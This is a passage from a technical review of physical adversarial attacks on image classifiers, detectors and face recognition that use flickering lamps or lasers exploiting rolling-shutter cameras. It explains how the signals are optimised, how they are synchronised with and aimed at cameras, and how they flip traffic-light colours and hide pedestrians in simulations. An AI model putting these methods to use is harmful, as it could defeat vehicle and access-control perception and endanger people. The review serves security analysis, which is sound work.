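To find the effect of brightening the lamp at moment $j$, the computer adds up the effects on every pixel in the $n$ rows collecting light at that moment. One pass back through the network gives all the pixel derivatives, from which the computer works out the direction of change for all 771 values at once. Without the shutter model, the attacker would have to try changes one at a time and photograph each result, which Sayles and colleagues say would be very slow.

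Gradient descent could push a value of $\hat f$ outside its allowed range of 0 to 1. The researchers avoided this by writing $\hat f=\tfrac12(\tanh v+1)$ and searching over $v$, which can take any value while $\hat f$ stays within that range.

### Why there is no limit on the pixels

The attack's objective doesn't penalize large changes to the image, because the stripes appear only in the recording. But flicker can only give a pixel values between the one it has with the lamp off and the one it has with the lamp fully on. The stripes therefore can't be darker than the scene under room light alone.

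People might still notice some of the signals the formula permits. At 1/2000 s, the signal repeats about 32 times a second, and the objective does not penalise a visible component at that frequency. The paper includes pictures of the scene as a person would see it, but no tests with observers.

A slower attack, from *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020), uses a coloured bulb to change the tint of a whole scene from one video frame to the next. It targets networks that recognise human actions in video. The attack leaves no stripes and would work with a global shutter, so it doesn't exploit the camera's hardware. Because people can see changes this slow, the attack's optimisation objective has to penalise both the size of the colour shifts and how abruptly they change.

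In digital tests, signals fitted to individual clips fooled the main network every time, with an average shift of 1% of the full brightness range. A single signal for all clips fooled it 93% of the time but needed an average shift of 15.5%, which would be easy to notice in a room. Flicker faster than the frame rate avoids this trade-off if the camera records row by row.

### Averaging over viewpoint, timing and colour

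The average in the objective is called expectation over transformation. Other researchers had developed this technique for printed three-dimensional objects, and Zimmer and colleagues later used it for their infrared patterns. At each step, the computer draws a new set of conditions at random and adjusts the signal to suit them. After many steps, the signal works reasonably well across the range of conditions, though not perfectly in any of them.

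To simulate different viewpoints, Sayles and colleagues rotated the object by any angle in the plane of the picture, flipped it, moved it off centre and enlarged it by up to 50%. They also raised or lowered the ambient light by up to 20%. They made these changes before adding the stripes, so that the object turned while the stripes stayed aligned with the rows of pixels, as happens when someone tilts a camera. The simulation didn't include views from other sides, because a flat photograph doesn't show them.

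The phase offset is specific to this kind of attack. The computer drew offsets from the signal's whole cycle, so stripes that leave the picture at one edge reappear at the other. A signal that works at most offsets therefore can't depend on a stripe landing in one particular place, such as a dark stripe hiding the mug's handle.

The paper doesn't report how much this requirement lowers the success rate. When Pony and colleagues required the universal signal in their video attack to work regardless of when it started, its success rate fell from 93% to 83%, and the average shift rose from 15.5% to 18%. The effect on stripes could be quite different, but some drop in success is likely because one signal has to work for many pictures.

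Colour errors arise because the red, green and blue parts of a lamp differ in strength, and because cameras apply their own colour correction. The researchers multiplied each colour channel of the simulated picture by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, then added a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2. They treated the channels separately, although they knew that red light also raises the green and blue values. Presumably they relied on the random range being wide enough to cover this. They note that the simulation could include the flicker of other mains-powered lamps in the same way.

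A signal that works well on average can still fail badly under some conditions. If the conditions differ too much, there may be no signal that suits them all, and the optimisation did not converge when ambient light varied widely. The researchers therefore computed separate signals for different levels of ambient light and for different exposure times, so that the attacker could switch to the one that fits. The attacker then has to know or guess the camera's current exposure time.

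### Which wrong answers stripes can reach

The stripes are translucent, so the mug stays visible through them. Each stripe has a single colour and runs the full width of the picture, so stripes cannot imitate another object's outline or texture as a sticker can. The exposure time also limits how sharp the stripes can be. If an exposure spans $n$ values of the signal, the lamp's contribution to neighbouring rows can differ by at most $1/n$ of its maximum. The change from darkest to brightest therefore takes at least four of the 252 rows at 1/2000 s and at least eleven at 1/750 s.

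Sayles and colleagues found that such patterns could not reliably produce a target class picked at random, so they developed a procedure they call affinity targeting. They first ran an untargeted attack on the object for only about 1,000 steps. From the wrong classes that the classifier now ranked highly, they discarded those close in meaning to the right answer, such as "cup" for a coffee mug, and kept the ten with the highest confidence. They then ran the full targeted attack on classes from that list.

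They tested this in simulation on five objects from ImageNet. For each object, they adjusted the brightness of one picture to stand in for the photographs with the lamp off and fully on. They then measured the share of pictures that the classifier gave the target label, over 200 random transformations and all phase offsets. The appendix lists seven targets per object:

| Object | Easiest target | Hardest target | Average of seven |
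|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Perfume, 99% | Pill bottle, 23% | 84% |
| Street sign | Monitor and park bench, 99% | Bubble, 26% | 62% |
| Teddy bear | Tennis ball, 92% | Wooden spoon, 62% | 72% |
| Soccer ball | Pinwheel, 96% | Thimble, 10% | 53% |
| Rifle | Bow, 76% | Space bar, 17% | 51% |

The main text makes the attack look more reliable than the appendix does. It lists only three targets per object, with success rates from 35% to 99%, while in the appendix's longer list, 12 of the 35 targets worked less than half the time. All 35 had already passed the selection, so the rate would probably be lower still for a class outside it. The researchers also drew the test conditions from the same ranges they had used to optimise the signals, so the rates don't show how well the attack would work outside those ranges.

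Some of the easy targets make intuitive sense. A mug crossed by translucent coloured bands looks a little like a perfume bottle or a candle. Photographs of screens often contain flicker bands, so a network trained on them may have learned to associate bands with the class "monitor". These explanations are guesses, and other easy targets are hard to explain, such as "park bench" for a striped street sign.

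Because of affinity targeting, the attack is more useful for hiding what an object is than for producing one specific wrong answer. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook a rifle can accept "bow" or "microphone", but the stripes may not be able to produce a particular label.

### The test with a phone

The researchers then lit real objects with coloured LEDs and photographed them with a Samsung Galaxy S7. Without the attack, the classifier labelled every photograph correctly, with an average confidence of 68%. With it, the results for the mug and the target "perfume" were as follows:

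| Exposure time | Photographs | Classified as "perfume" | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 167 | 84% | 69% |
| 1/750 s | 194 | 72% | 70% |

The researchers took the photographs from various angles and distances and used a separate signal for each exposure time. The classifier labeled a second object "whistle" in 79% of photographs.

The first figure is 84% in the abstract and text, but 86% in the caption under a set of sample photographs. With 167 photographs, the difference is three or four pictures. This is smaller than the sampling uncertainty, which is about six percentage points either way even if each photograph counts as an independent trial.

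At both exposure times, the success rate for the mug is below the 99% achieved in simulation for the same target. Sayles and colleagues report only that the physical results generally followed the simulated trend, and infer that a signal that does well in simulation will probably do well with a real lamp. In simulation, the attack remained stable until the object filled less than about a tenth of the picture. The physical evidence comes from one phone, one classifier and very few objects, at exposure times the researchers chose.

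### Face recognition under a flickering lamp

Around the same time, another group used room lighting to attack face recognition. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) presented a first version in *An Illumination Modulation-Based Adversarial Attack Against Automated Face Recognition System*. Several of the same researchers extended it in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adding a mathematical model and more experiments.

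The attack uses a white lamp that switches fully on and off at a regular rate. The resulting stripes vary only in width, spacing and tilt relative to the face, so the attacker doesn't need derivatives. The published procedure tries combinations in turn, checks the face recognition system's result for each and keeps the ones that work. This counts as black-box access, although the attacker still sees the system's outputs, including its measure of how much two faces differ.

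Fang and colleagues photographed three volunteers with a Huawei phone at an exposure of 1/4000 s. They targeted two stages of face recognition, starting with detection, where software finds the face in the picture. Wide dark stripes break up the eyes, nose and mouth. At a distance of 18 cm, with 300 photographs at each of six flicker rates, two detectors (MTCNN and RetinaFace) never found a face. A third, from the Dlib library, missed between 93% and 98% of the faces. When they rotated the camera so that the stripes crossed the face at other angles, all three detectors failed every time.

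They also report that Dlib still missed 95.67% of faces at 23 cm and 92.67% at 28 cm. The paper describes 30 photographs per distance, which cannot produce those percentages, though 300 could. Even 28 cm is very close for a camera at a door.

The second stage was verification, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts a match if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold. Under narrower stripes, three verification networks accepted pictures of different volunteers as the same person. At one flicker rate, all three networks accepted every pair. At a faster rate, FaceNet still accepted every pair, but Dlib's network accepted 89% and ArcFace 69%.

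Both pictures in each pair carried stripes, so the networks may simply have matched the stripes, which makes these rates less alarming than they look. To exploit the result, an attacker would have to control the lamp both when the rightful user registered and during the break-in, an assumption Fang and colleagues state in their threat model. The paper doesn't test a striped picture of the intruder against a normal picture of the user, which would show whether the attack works without tampering at registration.

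The stripes were also unusually strong. The lamp stayed off for longer than the exposure, so some rows collected none of its light. These rows are nearly black if the lamp is the main light in the room. The researchers write that the attack still worked with daylight from windows and other lamps on, but they give no success rates. By contrast, the coloured stripes that Guo and colleagues cast on traffic signs misled the sign classifier but had almost no effect on the detector that finds the sign.

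Fang and colleagues assume that nobody sees flicker above 200 Hz. Their lamp flickered at 500 to 1,000 Hz in the detection tests. The phantom array studies found that some people can notice flicker this fast as a trail of images when they move their eyes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Attack on Face Authentication Systems Through Rolling Shutter Mechanism*, optimised stripe patterns with an evolutionary method. This method randomly varies a set of candidate patterns, keeps the most successful and repeats, so it needs no access to the network's internals. They report success against several face recognition models and against verification services from large technology companies. They describe the attack as a possible backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a system respond as the attacker wants whenever it appears. The trigger here is the stripe pattern, which the camera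 adds to the picture during the exposure.

### Newer vision models

Almost all the networks in these experiments are old. ResNet-101 and FaceNet date from 2015, and Dlib's face detector relies on hand-designed edge features. When Domeke and colleagues reviewed earlier work in September 2026, every rolling-shutter attack they cited was from 2021 or 2022. No published work appears to test rolling-shutter stripes on a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture in words.

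*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) used software to relight pictures and searched for the lighting that caused the most errors. This lighting lowered the accuracy of six versions of the models LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP by 10 to 16 percentage points. Random lighting changes lowered it by only 3 to 10 points, so the search accounted for part of the drop.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) used a real flashlight to cast a coloured triangle onto part of a scene, and vision-language models then described the scene incorrectly. Among models that match pictures to text, OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP failed more often than OpenAI's CLIP.

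Neither experiment involved a rolling shutter, and in the second the light was steady and visible to anyone in the room. But they suggest that newer models remain sensitive to unusual lighting, so stripes may still work. Using the method of Sayles and colleagues on a commercial model would be difficult because its owner normally keeps the internals private, so the attacker cannot calculate the gradient. An attacker could instead optimise the stripes on an open model and hope that they also mislead the private one, or use a search like those of Fang and Wang, which requires only the system's output.

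## Shining light directly into the lens

An attacker who shines a light directly into the camera can work outdoors and from tens of metres away, because a narrow beam loses little strength with distance and only has to cover a small lens. A lamp that lights an object has to be bright enough to show up against the daylight or room light already on it, and the experiments with mugs and faces took place indoors. To attack the camera directly, the attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to keep the beam on the lens.

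### Glare instead of reflected light

Light that goes straight into the lens brightens the affected rows whatever the scene contains, even where a black surface would hardly reflect a lamp. The second term of the image equation therefore no longer includes the object:

$$i(x,y)=\min\bigl(I_{amb}(x,y)+B(x,y)\,g(y),\;i_{max}\bigr).$$

Here $B(x,y)$ is the glare that the light would leave on the sensor if it stayed on, $g(y)$ is again the share of the signal that row $y$ collects, and $i_{max}$ is the value at which a pixel saturates. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar sum to simulate laser attacks on traffic light recognition. It adds the laser's contribution to the finished pixel values, which overstates the laser's effect on bright surfaces. With the standard gamma exponent of 2.2, laser light that produces a pixel value of 100 in the dark would raise a pixel from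 150 to about 175, but simple addition gives 250.

The glare depends on the optics and is rarely even. Yan and colleagues found that stripes were brighter on the side the laser came from, and that wear on the lens scattered bright specks across them. When Köhler and colleagues moved their laser further to the side, the disturbance weakened on a webcam but grew stronger on a surveillance camera, because its glass dome bent more of the beam towards the lens.

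A laser has a single colour, so at moderate strength it mostly affects one of the three colour channels and tints the rows. A stronger beam saturates all three channels and turns the rows white.

Because the stripes cut across everything in view, an attacker can disrupt a model without knowing anything about it. But without feedback from the camera, the attacker in Köhler and colleagues' study cannot choose where the stripes fall or target a particular object. Knowing the camera's timing from its datasheet helps, but the researchers also disturbed cameras without that information.

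### How many rows one flash reaches

The height of a stripe depends on the exposure time $t_e$, the row time $t_r$ and the length of the flash, $t_{on}$. Suppose the flash begins at a time $o$ after the most recent row started its exposure, where $o$ is less than one row time. Köhler and colleagues give the number of affected rows as

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{t_e-o}{t_r}\right\rceil+\left\lceil\frac{t_{on}+o}{t_r}\right\rceil-1,$$

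where the brackets mean rounding up. The first term counts the rows that are already collecting light when the flash begins. The second counts the most recent of those rows again, plus every row that starts before the flash ends. Subtracting one corrects for the row that appears in both terms.

The attacker doesn't know $o$, so the researchers give bounds that hold for any value of it:

$$\left\lceil\frac{t_e}{t_r}\right\rceil+\left\lceil\frac{t_{on}}{t_r}\right\rceil-2\;\le\;N\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{t_e}{t_r}\right\rceil+\left\lceil\frac{t_{on}}{t_r}\right\rceil.$$

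These bounds can be tightened. For a given flash, $N$ is $(t_e+t_{on})/t_r$ rounded up or down, so the unknown offset changes the stripe's height by at most one row.

With the surveillance camera's row time of 18.5 microseconds and its cloudy-day exposure of 200 microseconds, a 100-microsecond flash would reach 16 or 17 rows. About five rows would collect the whole flash, and the stripe would fade out over roughly five more on each side. A shorter flash makes the stripe fainter but can't shrink it below ten rows, because at least ten rows are always collecting light at once.

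The formula allows a flash to light a single row in one case, when the exposure is shorter than two row times. The same camera's sunny-day exposure of 32 microseconds is short enough, so for about 5 of every 18.5 microseconds only one row is collecting light. The flash would have to fit within those 5 microseconds, and an attacker who can't see the camera's timing could manage that only by luck. A flash that brief would also deliver very little light.

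Köhler and colleagues checked the formula by varying the exposure and flash length on the surveillance camera and a webcam, in a closed space with little or no other light. The number of affected rows closely matched the prediction for both cameras.

### Eight cameras

The same researchers produced stripes on seven rolling-shutter cameras: the webcam, the surveillance camera, four home security cameras and an iPhone 7. Each camera faced a printed picture of a busy road junction. The one global-shutter camera, which had a CCD sensor, recorded no stripes.

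This trial shows that the effect is common among cheap and mid-priced cameras, but it recorded only whether stripes appeared, not how often each camera's stripes misled a model. The result from one global-shutter camera would be weak evidence by itself, but the image equation predicts the same result, because $g(y)$ has the same value in every row if all rows share one exposure.

### Hiding objects from a detector

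An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds in a picture and names it. To measure how stripes affect this task, Köhler and colleagues recorded stripe patterns with the surveillance camera in the dark and laid them over frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos. They reused the same frames with many patterns, which produced about 7 million striped frames. They then ran SSD, a detector built for speed, and Faster R-CNN, which is slower and more accurate, on the striped frames.

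They scored each object by comparing boxes from the clean and striped versions of a frame, using a measure called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}.$$

An object counted as hidden if no box in the striped frame had an IoU above 0.5 with the original box. The original boxes were the detector's own output on the clean frame, so a false detection that disappeared under the stripes also counted as a hidden object.

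The researchers compared four flicker rates that put the same amount of light into each frame. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones, especially when the objects were small. Detectors rely on fine detail such as edges, and each stripe adds two false edges that run the full width of the picture.

At the fastest rate and an exposure of 200 microseconds, the stripes hid 82% of objects from SSD and 51% from Faster R-CNN. These figures apparently combine results for all the flash lengths tested. With the longest flashes alone, the shares rose to 90% and 65%. The stripes hid fewer objects at shorter exposures.

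The paper's abstract, however, gives the share of objects an attacker can hide as "up to 75%", and its conclusion repeats that figure for SSD. The abstract of an earlier version gives the same figure but adds that the attacker limits the disturbance to keep the attack inconspicuous. That condition, which the published abstract omits, probably explains the difference. If so, 75% is the maximum when the attacker limits the stripes in this way, and 82% and 90% are the results without that limit.

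The 90% setting was conspicuous. The laser was on 40% of the time, and because the exposure spread each flash over additional rows, the light reached about 55% of all rows, as calculated with the affected-row formula.

All of these percentages come from simulations in which the researchers added real patterns to videos already recorded by other cameras. The simulations therefore leave out any reaction by the camera, such as a change in exposure or focus.

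The researchers also tried the stripes in a driving simulator, on an open-source driving system called Pylot. They disturbed only its wide-angle camera, which it used to detect objects and lanes. A pedestrian or a cyclist then crossed the road in front of the car, with these rates of collision:

| Scene and detector | Without stripes | With stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
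| Cyclist, SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

Faster R-CNN lost fewer objects than SSD in the video study, yet it did much worse with the cyclist. The share of objects that a detector loses is a poor guide to how a car will behave, because a collision depends on which object disappears and for how long. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because the paper describes 50 runs per scene, which can produce only even percentages, and nearly all the reported rates are odd.

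### Stripes compared with dazzling

Dazzling a camera is easy, but the attack is easy to notice. Some surveillance systems raise an alarm when the whole picture changes suddenly or becomes too bright, or when the camera's exposure changes by a large amount. In bright surroundings, dazzling may also leave much of the picture usable, because the glare weakens quickly away from its centre.

To find out whether such alarms would detect stripes, Köhler and colleagues took ten pairs of consecutive frames from each of 100 driving videos. They left the first frame clean and added stripes or glare to the second. They then used standard measures of image similarity to calculate how much the picture had changed. A simple alarm would go off whenever the change exceeded a fixed threshold.

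With the threshold set so that normal driving never caused a false alarm, one measure caught all of the dazzling attacks but only 6.55% of the rolling-shutter attacks. The 6.55% is for an exposure of 32 microseconds, at which the stripes are weakest. The attacks that hid the most objects, with hiding rates of 82% and 90%, used an exposure of 200 microseconds. Their stripes changed the picture more, although still less than dazzling did.

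Driving footage also favours the attacker in this comparison, because the view from a moving car changes a lot between frames and the threshold has to be high. A fixed surveillance camera on a quiet street records much smaller changes and could use a lower threshold, which would probably catch more stripes. The comparison covers only general measures of image change, and a small network that the researchers trained to recognise stripes was far more successful.

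### Changing the colour of a traffic light

Yan and colleagues wanted to cause a specific error rather than hide objects at random. They placed one coloured stripe over a traffic light so that software would misclassify red as green or green as red.

Traffic light software usually finds the light in the image first, then classifies its colour. The attack has to change the colour result without preventing the software from finding the light, because a car that finds no light where its map shows one can slow down.

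In tests with the YOLOv4 detector, a stripe that covered the entire traffic light hardly affected detection. A stripe whose edge crossed the light lowered the detector's confidence sharply, presumably because it broke up the outline. Very wide stripes also interfered with detection. The researchers therefore chose a stripe 1.5 times as tall as the light. They calculated its height from the length of the flash alone, but according to Köhler and colleagues' formula, the exposure adds more rows. An exposure of one millisecond would add about 44 rows on the main camera in their tests. In dim conditions, the real stripe could be much taller than planned.

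The right strength also depends on the scene. In one example, a red laser turned a green light red over a continuous range of strengths, but a green laser turned a red light green only at scattered strengths with no obvious pattern. The researchers therefore simulated stripes of many strengths on a photograph of the target traffic light and used those that worked. In a small comparison, settings from this search succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 20 for settings a volunteer chose by eye.

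This attacker needs more information than the one who hides objects at random. The search requires pictures of the target light and a recognition system to test them on, and the researchers assume the attacker can obtain the same camera or vehicle beforehand.

The attack was simulated on 498 traffic lights in public driving images. With the best settings for each light, it turned 45 of 248 red lights green (18%) and 86 of 250 green lights red (34%). The best single setting for all images changed 14.5% of the red lights and 26.8% of the green ones. Most of the lights that didn't change under that setting didn't change under any other setting either.

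### Results with real cameras

Yan and colleagues then used real lasers, five cameras and a traffic light with lamps half the normal diameter. They placed the light 5 to 15 metres away, in up to 120 combinations of distance, position and direction for each colour. Two systems interpreted the pictures: Apollo, an open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, and a network that a developer had built for a traffic light competition run by the company Nexar. The success rates were:

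| Camera | Red to green, Apollo | Red to green, Nexar | Green to red, Apollo | Green to red, Nexar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR0132AT board | 32% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15% | 1% | 39% | 21% |
| OPPO phone | 4% | 60% | 32% | 45% |
| OpenMV board | 17% | 0% | 47% | 100% |

The abstract reports maximum success rates of 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red. Both are averages over the two systems for the AR0132AT sensor, which the researchers believe Tesla used, based on posts in online forums. However, the red-to-green attack had a slightly higher average success rate on the OPPO phone, at 32%.

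Across all cameras and both systems, the paper reports averages of 20.53% for red to green and 44.95% for green to red. The first figure matches the table, but the second looks like a mistake, because the green-to-red results average 53.9%. Averaging Apollo's green-to-red rate with the share of red lights that the Nexar network failed to find gives exactly 44.95%.

Making a system mistake a green light for red was usually easier than the reverse. The paper says this held for every system and camera, but its table has two exceptions, the Xiaomi dashcam with Apollo and the OPPO phone with Nexar. The recognition system mattered as much as the camera. Given the same phone pictures, Apollo misidentified red lights as green in 4% of cases and Nexar in 60%.

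Many of the failed attacks still disrupted the system because it no longer detected a traffic light. With the OpenMV camera, the Nexar network failed to detect any red light under the stripe. Missed detections became more common as the traffic light moved further away and appeared smaller in the image.

### A moving vehicle

The researchers tested a moving car in two ways, with very different results. In the first test, they put the laser inside the car, so that it always pointed at the camera, and drove towards a traffic light from 30 metres away at 5 to 20 km/h. The attack changed the recognised colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs (85.2%). In the best runs, the wrong colour lasted for more than a second.

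They then moved the laser to the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and a researcher aimed it by hand. According to the paper, the laser stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 runs. That is 87.5%, although the paper gives 89.8%. The attack turned red into green in 16 of 38 runs (42%) and green into red in 9 of 50 (18%). With a stationary camera, green to red had been easier. The conference slides by Yan and colleagues give only the combined figure of 28.4%, which does not show this reversal.

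If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred experiments. The researchers don't explain the reversal. They attribute the lower overall rate to unsteady aiming and expect an automatic system to do better. That is plausible, but the laser inside the car avoided every problem of aiming from a distance, so 85.2% is weak evidence of how well an attacker at the roadside would do.

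The researchers replayed their best results in a driving simulator with Apollo controlling the car. The car began to brake or drive off within half a second of a change in the recognised colour, and in some runs it drove through a red light or stopped in the middle of the junction. These runs show what a successful attack could cause, but they don't measure how often that would happen.

The attack is also easier to notice than flickering room light. In the researchers' example, the beam would be about 15 cm wide after 40 metres, much wider than the lens, so some of it could reach the people in the car. The researchers warn that the light could injure the occupants' eyes, and they ran their tests in an enclosed area under laser safety rules.

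Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, point out that the attacker must synchronise with the camera and track the car. Their own attack uses a printed pattern below the traffic light and needs neither. A team that included Chen and Rampazzi instead aimed the laser at the traffic light. Mirrors inside the light scatter the beam, and the camera records the result as part of the scene. This target stays still, and the attack doesn't need a rolling shutter.

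## Keeping the stripes in place on a moving camera

A car's camera photographs the same traffic sign many times as the car approaches. At 10 km/h, a car takes about eight seconds to go from 32 metres to 10 metres from a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 240 pictures in that time. If the stripes make the classifier switch between wrong answers, the driving software can treat this as a fault and stop the car or hand control to the driver. Guo and colleagues therefore tried to keep the wrong answer the same from frame to frame. Their system, GhostStripe, lights the sign with a flickering LED, so the attacker doesn't have to keep a beam aimed at a moving lens.

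To keep the same stripes on the sign, the LED's signal has to repeat at the camera's frame rate, start at the right moment in each frame, and follow the sign as it moves and grows in the picture.

### Matching the frame rate

Like the signal for the coffee mug, a signal for a whole picture of $N$ rows has to last for

$$t_{cap}=N\,t_r+t_e.$$

The camera starts a new frame every $T_{frame}$ seconds, which usually differs slightly from the signal's length, $t_{cap}$. If the LED repeats its signal without a break, the signal's starting point shifts by $T_{frame}-t_{cap}$ each frame, and the stripes roll through the picture. GhostStripe prevents this by adding a filler period after each repetition, so that the signal repeats exactly once per frame.

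Even a small mismatch matters, as a calculation that isn't from the paper shows. Suppose the signal repeats at 30 Hz and the camera runs at 29.97 frames a second, a standard video rate that people often round to 30. The slip per frame is

$$\frac{1}{29.97}\,\text{s}-\frac{1}{30}\,\text{s}\approx 33\ \mu\text{s}.$$

If the light repeats its pattern 30 times a second and the camera records 29.97 frames a second, the stripes move up by about one row per frame at a row time of 30 microseconds. Nobody would notice this in a single photograph, but after ten seconds the stripes have moved about 330 rows, nearly a third of the height of a 1,088-row picture. To keep the drift below 15 rows over an eight-second approach, the two rates would have to agree to within about 0.006%, but these differ by 0.1%. Guo and colleagues assume the attacker can find out the frame rate in advance, for example from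 a datasheet, but a rounded figure would not be precise enough.

### Matching the phase

Once the rates match, the stripes stand still, but the attacker doesn't know the phase offset and so can't tell which part of the pattern will cover the sign. The classifier may then give a stable wrong answer that the attacker didn't choose.

An attacker who doesn't know the phase can optimise the signal for average success over all offsets, as Sayles and colleagues did. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, a signal optimised for every offset made the classifier misread a stop sign in 87.2% of cases with white-box access and 81.1% with black-box access. When the attacker knew the phase to within a tenth of the sign's height, the signal made the classifier read the sign as "priority road", the attacker's chosen answer, every time.

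Not every attack needs this precision. In a comparison of optical attacks, Domeke and colleagues say the need for an exact phase match varies among rolling-shutter attacks. Köhler and colleagues hid objects at random using laser stripes that could fall anywhere in the picture.

### Following the sign

Traffic sign software finds the sign in the picture, crops it, and passes only the crop to the classifier. As the car approaches, the sign grows and usually moves up the picture, so stripes that stay still in the picture slide across the sign.

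For a camera with focal length $L$, sensor height $h_s$ and $R$ rows, a sign of height $H$ at distance $Z$ covers

$$N_{sign}=\frac{L\,H}{Z}\cdot\frac{R}{h_s}$$

rows. If the camera points straight ahead and the sign's top edge is a height $Y$ above it, that edge appears at row

$$N_{up}=\frac{R}{2}-\frac{L\,Y}{Z}\cdot\frac{R}{h_s}.$$

The table applies these formulas to the camera in the outdoor test, which has a 12 mm lens and 1,088 rows on a sensor 3.26 mm high. The sign's height (75 cm) and the height of its top edge above the camera (1.3 metres) are assumptions for illustration. The last column compares the number of rows that start during a 1/1000 s exposure with the height of the sign.

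| Distance | Row of the top edge | Height of the sign | Exposure as a share of the sign's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 370 | 100 rows | 33% |
| 20 m | 284 | 150 rows | 22% |
| 10 m | 23 | 300 rows | 11% |

The top edge of the sign moves by about 350 rows during the approach, slightly more than the stripes would drift in ten seconds if the attack repeated its pattern at 30 Hz and the camera recorded 29.97 frames a second. The sign also triples in height, so the attack has to stretch its pattern as well as move it.

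GhostStripe waits until the camera reaches the sign's top row, then plays a signal that lasts

$$t_{att}=N_{sign}\,t_r+t_e.$$

In this example, the signal lasts 4 milliseconds at 30 metres and 10 milliseconds at 10 metres. Calculating a new signal for every frame would take too long, so the researchers prepare one for the smallest sign the software can detect and stretch it as the car gets closer. The exposure time stays the same, so the stripes are blurrier relative to the sign when the car is far away.

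A laser rangefinder at the roadside measures the distance to the car. The researchers could use this distance to estimate the sign's position and height in the picture to within 20 rows. In the example, an error of 20 rows would be 7% of the sign's height at 10 metres but 20% at 30 metres. The system can follow only one car at a time.

### The two versions of GhostStripe

GhostStripe1 matches the camera's frame rate and tracks the car, but the attacker doesn't know the phase. A short burst of flicker might miss the rows that capture the sign, so the attack repeats the pattern throughout the frame. It requires no contact with the car.

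GhostStripe2 also matches the phase, using a sensor clamped to the power cable of the victim's camera. The camera's current rises and falls as it records each frame, which changes the magnetic field around the cable. The sensor detects a spike in every frame and sends a radio signal to the LED's controller. The spike doesn't coincide exactly with the start of the frame, so the attacker has to measure the delay between them beforehand. Guo and colleagues measured it on another camera of the same model.

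For both versions, the attacker needs to know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, and to have a copy of the classifier. GhostStripe2 also needs a sensor attached, which Guo and colleagues suggest a dishonest garage could do. Because attaching it takes more than control of the camera's surroundings, GhostStripe1 is a better guide to what a stranger at the roadside could do.

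### The outdoor test

The researchers mounted one camera model, the Leopard Imaging AR023ZWDR, behind the windscreen of a real car. It is the default main camera in the reference hardware for Baidu's Apollo driving platform. They planned the attack for an exposure time of 1/1000 s. They then drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h during the day, in partly cloudy weather.

The classifier was an eight-layer network based on AlexNet, a design from 2012. The researchers trained it on a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic sign images in 43 classes. It classified 95.35% of the collection's test images correctly and made no mistakes on the researchers' own footage when there was no attack.

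They compared GhostStripe with random stripes and with a signal that repeated without any synchronisation. They also ran GhostStripe2 without tracking, using a signal prepared for a single position of the car. The average results were:

| Attack | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Unsynchronised replay | 54.5% | 22.4% |
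| GhostStripe1, white-box | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe1, black-box | 73.4% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2, white-box | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |
| GhostStripe2, black-box | at least 89.5% in every run | 82.4% |

For GhostStripe2, the main wrong answer is the chosen target, "priority road". For the attacks without a target, it is the most common wrong answer in a run.

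Unsynchronised replay misled the classifier in more than half of the frames, but its answers kept changing. To measure this, the researchers calculated the entropy of the answers in windows of 1.5 seconds:

$$-\sum_k q_k\log q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of frames in the window that received answer $k$. Entropy is zero if all the answers are the same and rises as they become more varied. The average for unsynchronised replay was 2.55. If the researchers used logarithms to base 2, as is common, this is about as varied as six answers that each appear equally often.

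GhostStripe1 used the same light signals as unsynchronised replay, so its better results come from timing and tracking. Its success still varied a lot between runs. With white-box access, it misled the classifier in 96.8% of frames in the median run but only 81.5% on average, so a minority of runs must have gone badly. The random phase offset is a likely reason, because some offsets put a less effective part of the pattern on the sign.

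Without tracking, GhostStripe2 produced its target in only 35.3% of frames. The classifier read the sign correctly in more than half of the frames. Repeated correct answers lower entropy too, so the low average entropy of 0.50 doesn't mean the attack worked well.

The paper's headline figures come from the best runs, in which the main wrong answer appeared in more than 94% of frames for GhostStripe1 and 97% for GhostStripe2. The project's web page, *GhostStripe*, gives only these two figures. GhostStripe2 averaged about 83%, not far below its best run, though in its worst run the target appeared in only 56.6% of frames. GhostStripe1 averaged about 50%, just over half the figure for its best run. In roughly two-thirds of its runs, the main wrong answer appeared in less than 56.6% of frames, the figure for GhostStripe2's worst run.

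When the sign first came into view, GhostStripe2 misled the classifier in 77.6% of frames but produced the target class in only 46.7%. Within 25 metres, these shares rose above 97% and 80%. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker results at long range to dimmer LED light and blurrier stripes. Tracking errors may also contribute, because an error of one row covers a larger share of a sign that looks smaller.

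The researchers found no clear effect of speed at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, but these are low speeds for a road. In the earlier example, the sign grows by about 3 rows per frame when the car is 10 metres away and driving at 10 km/h. At 100 km/h, it would grow by about 28 rows per frame, so any delay in tracking would matter much more. The researchers acknowledge that very fast cars might need a faster system.

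### Signs that were harder to attack

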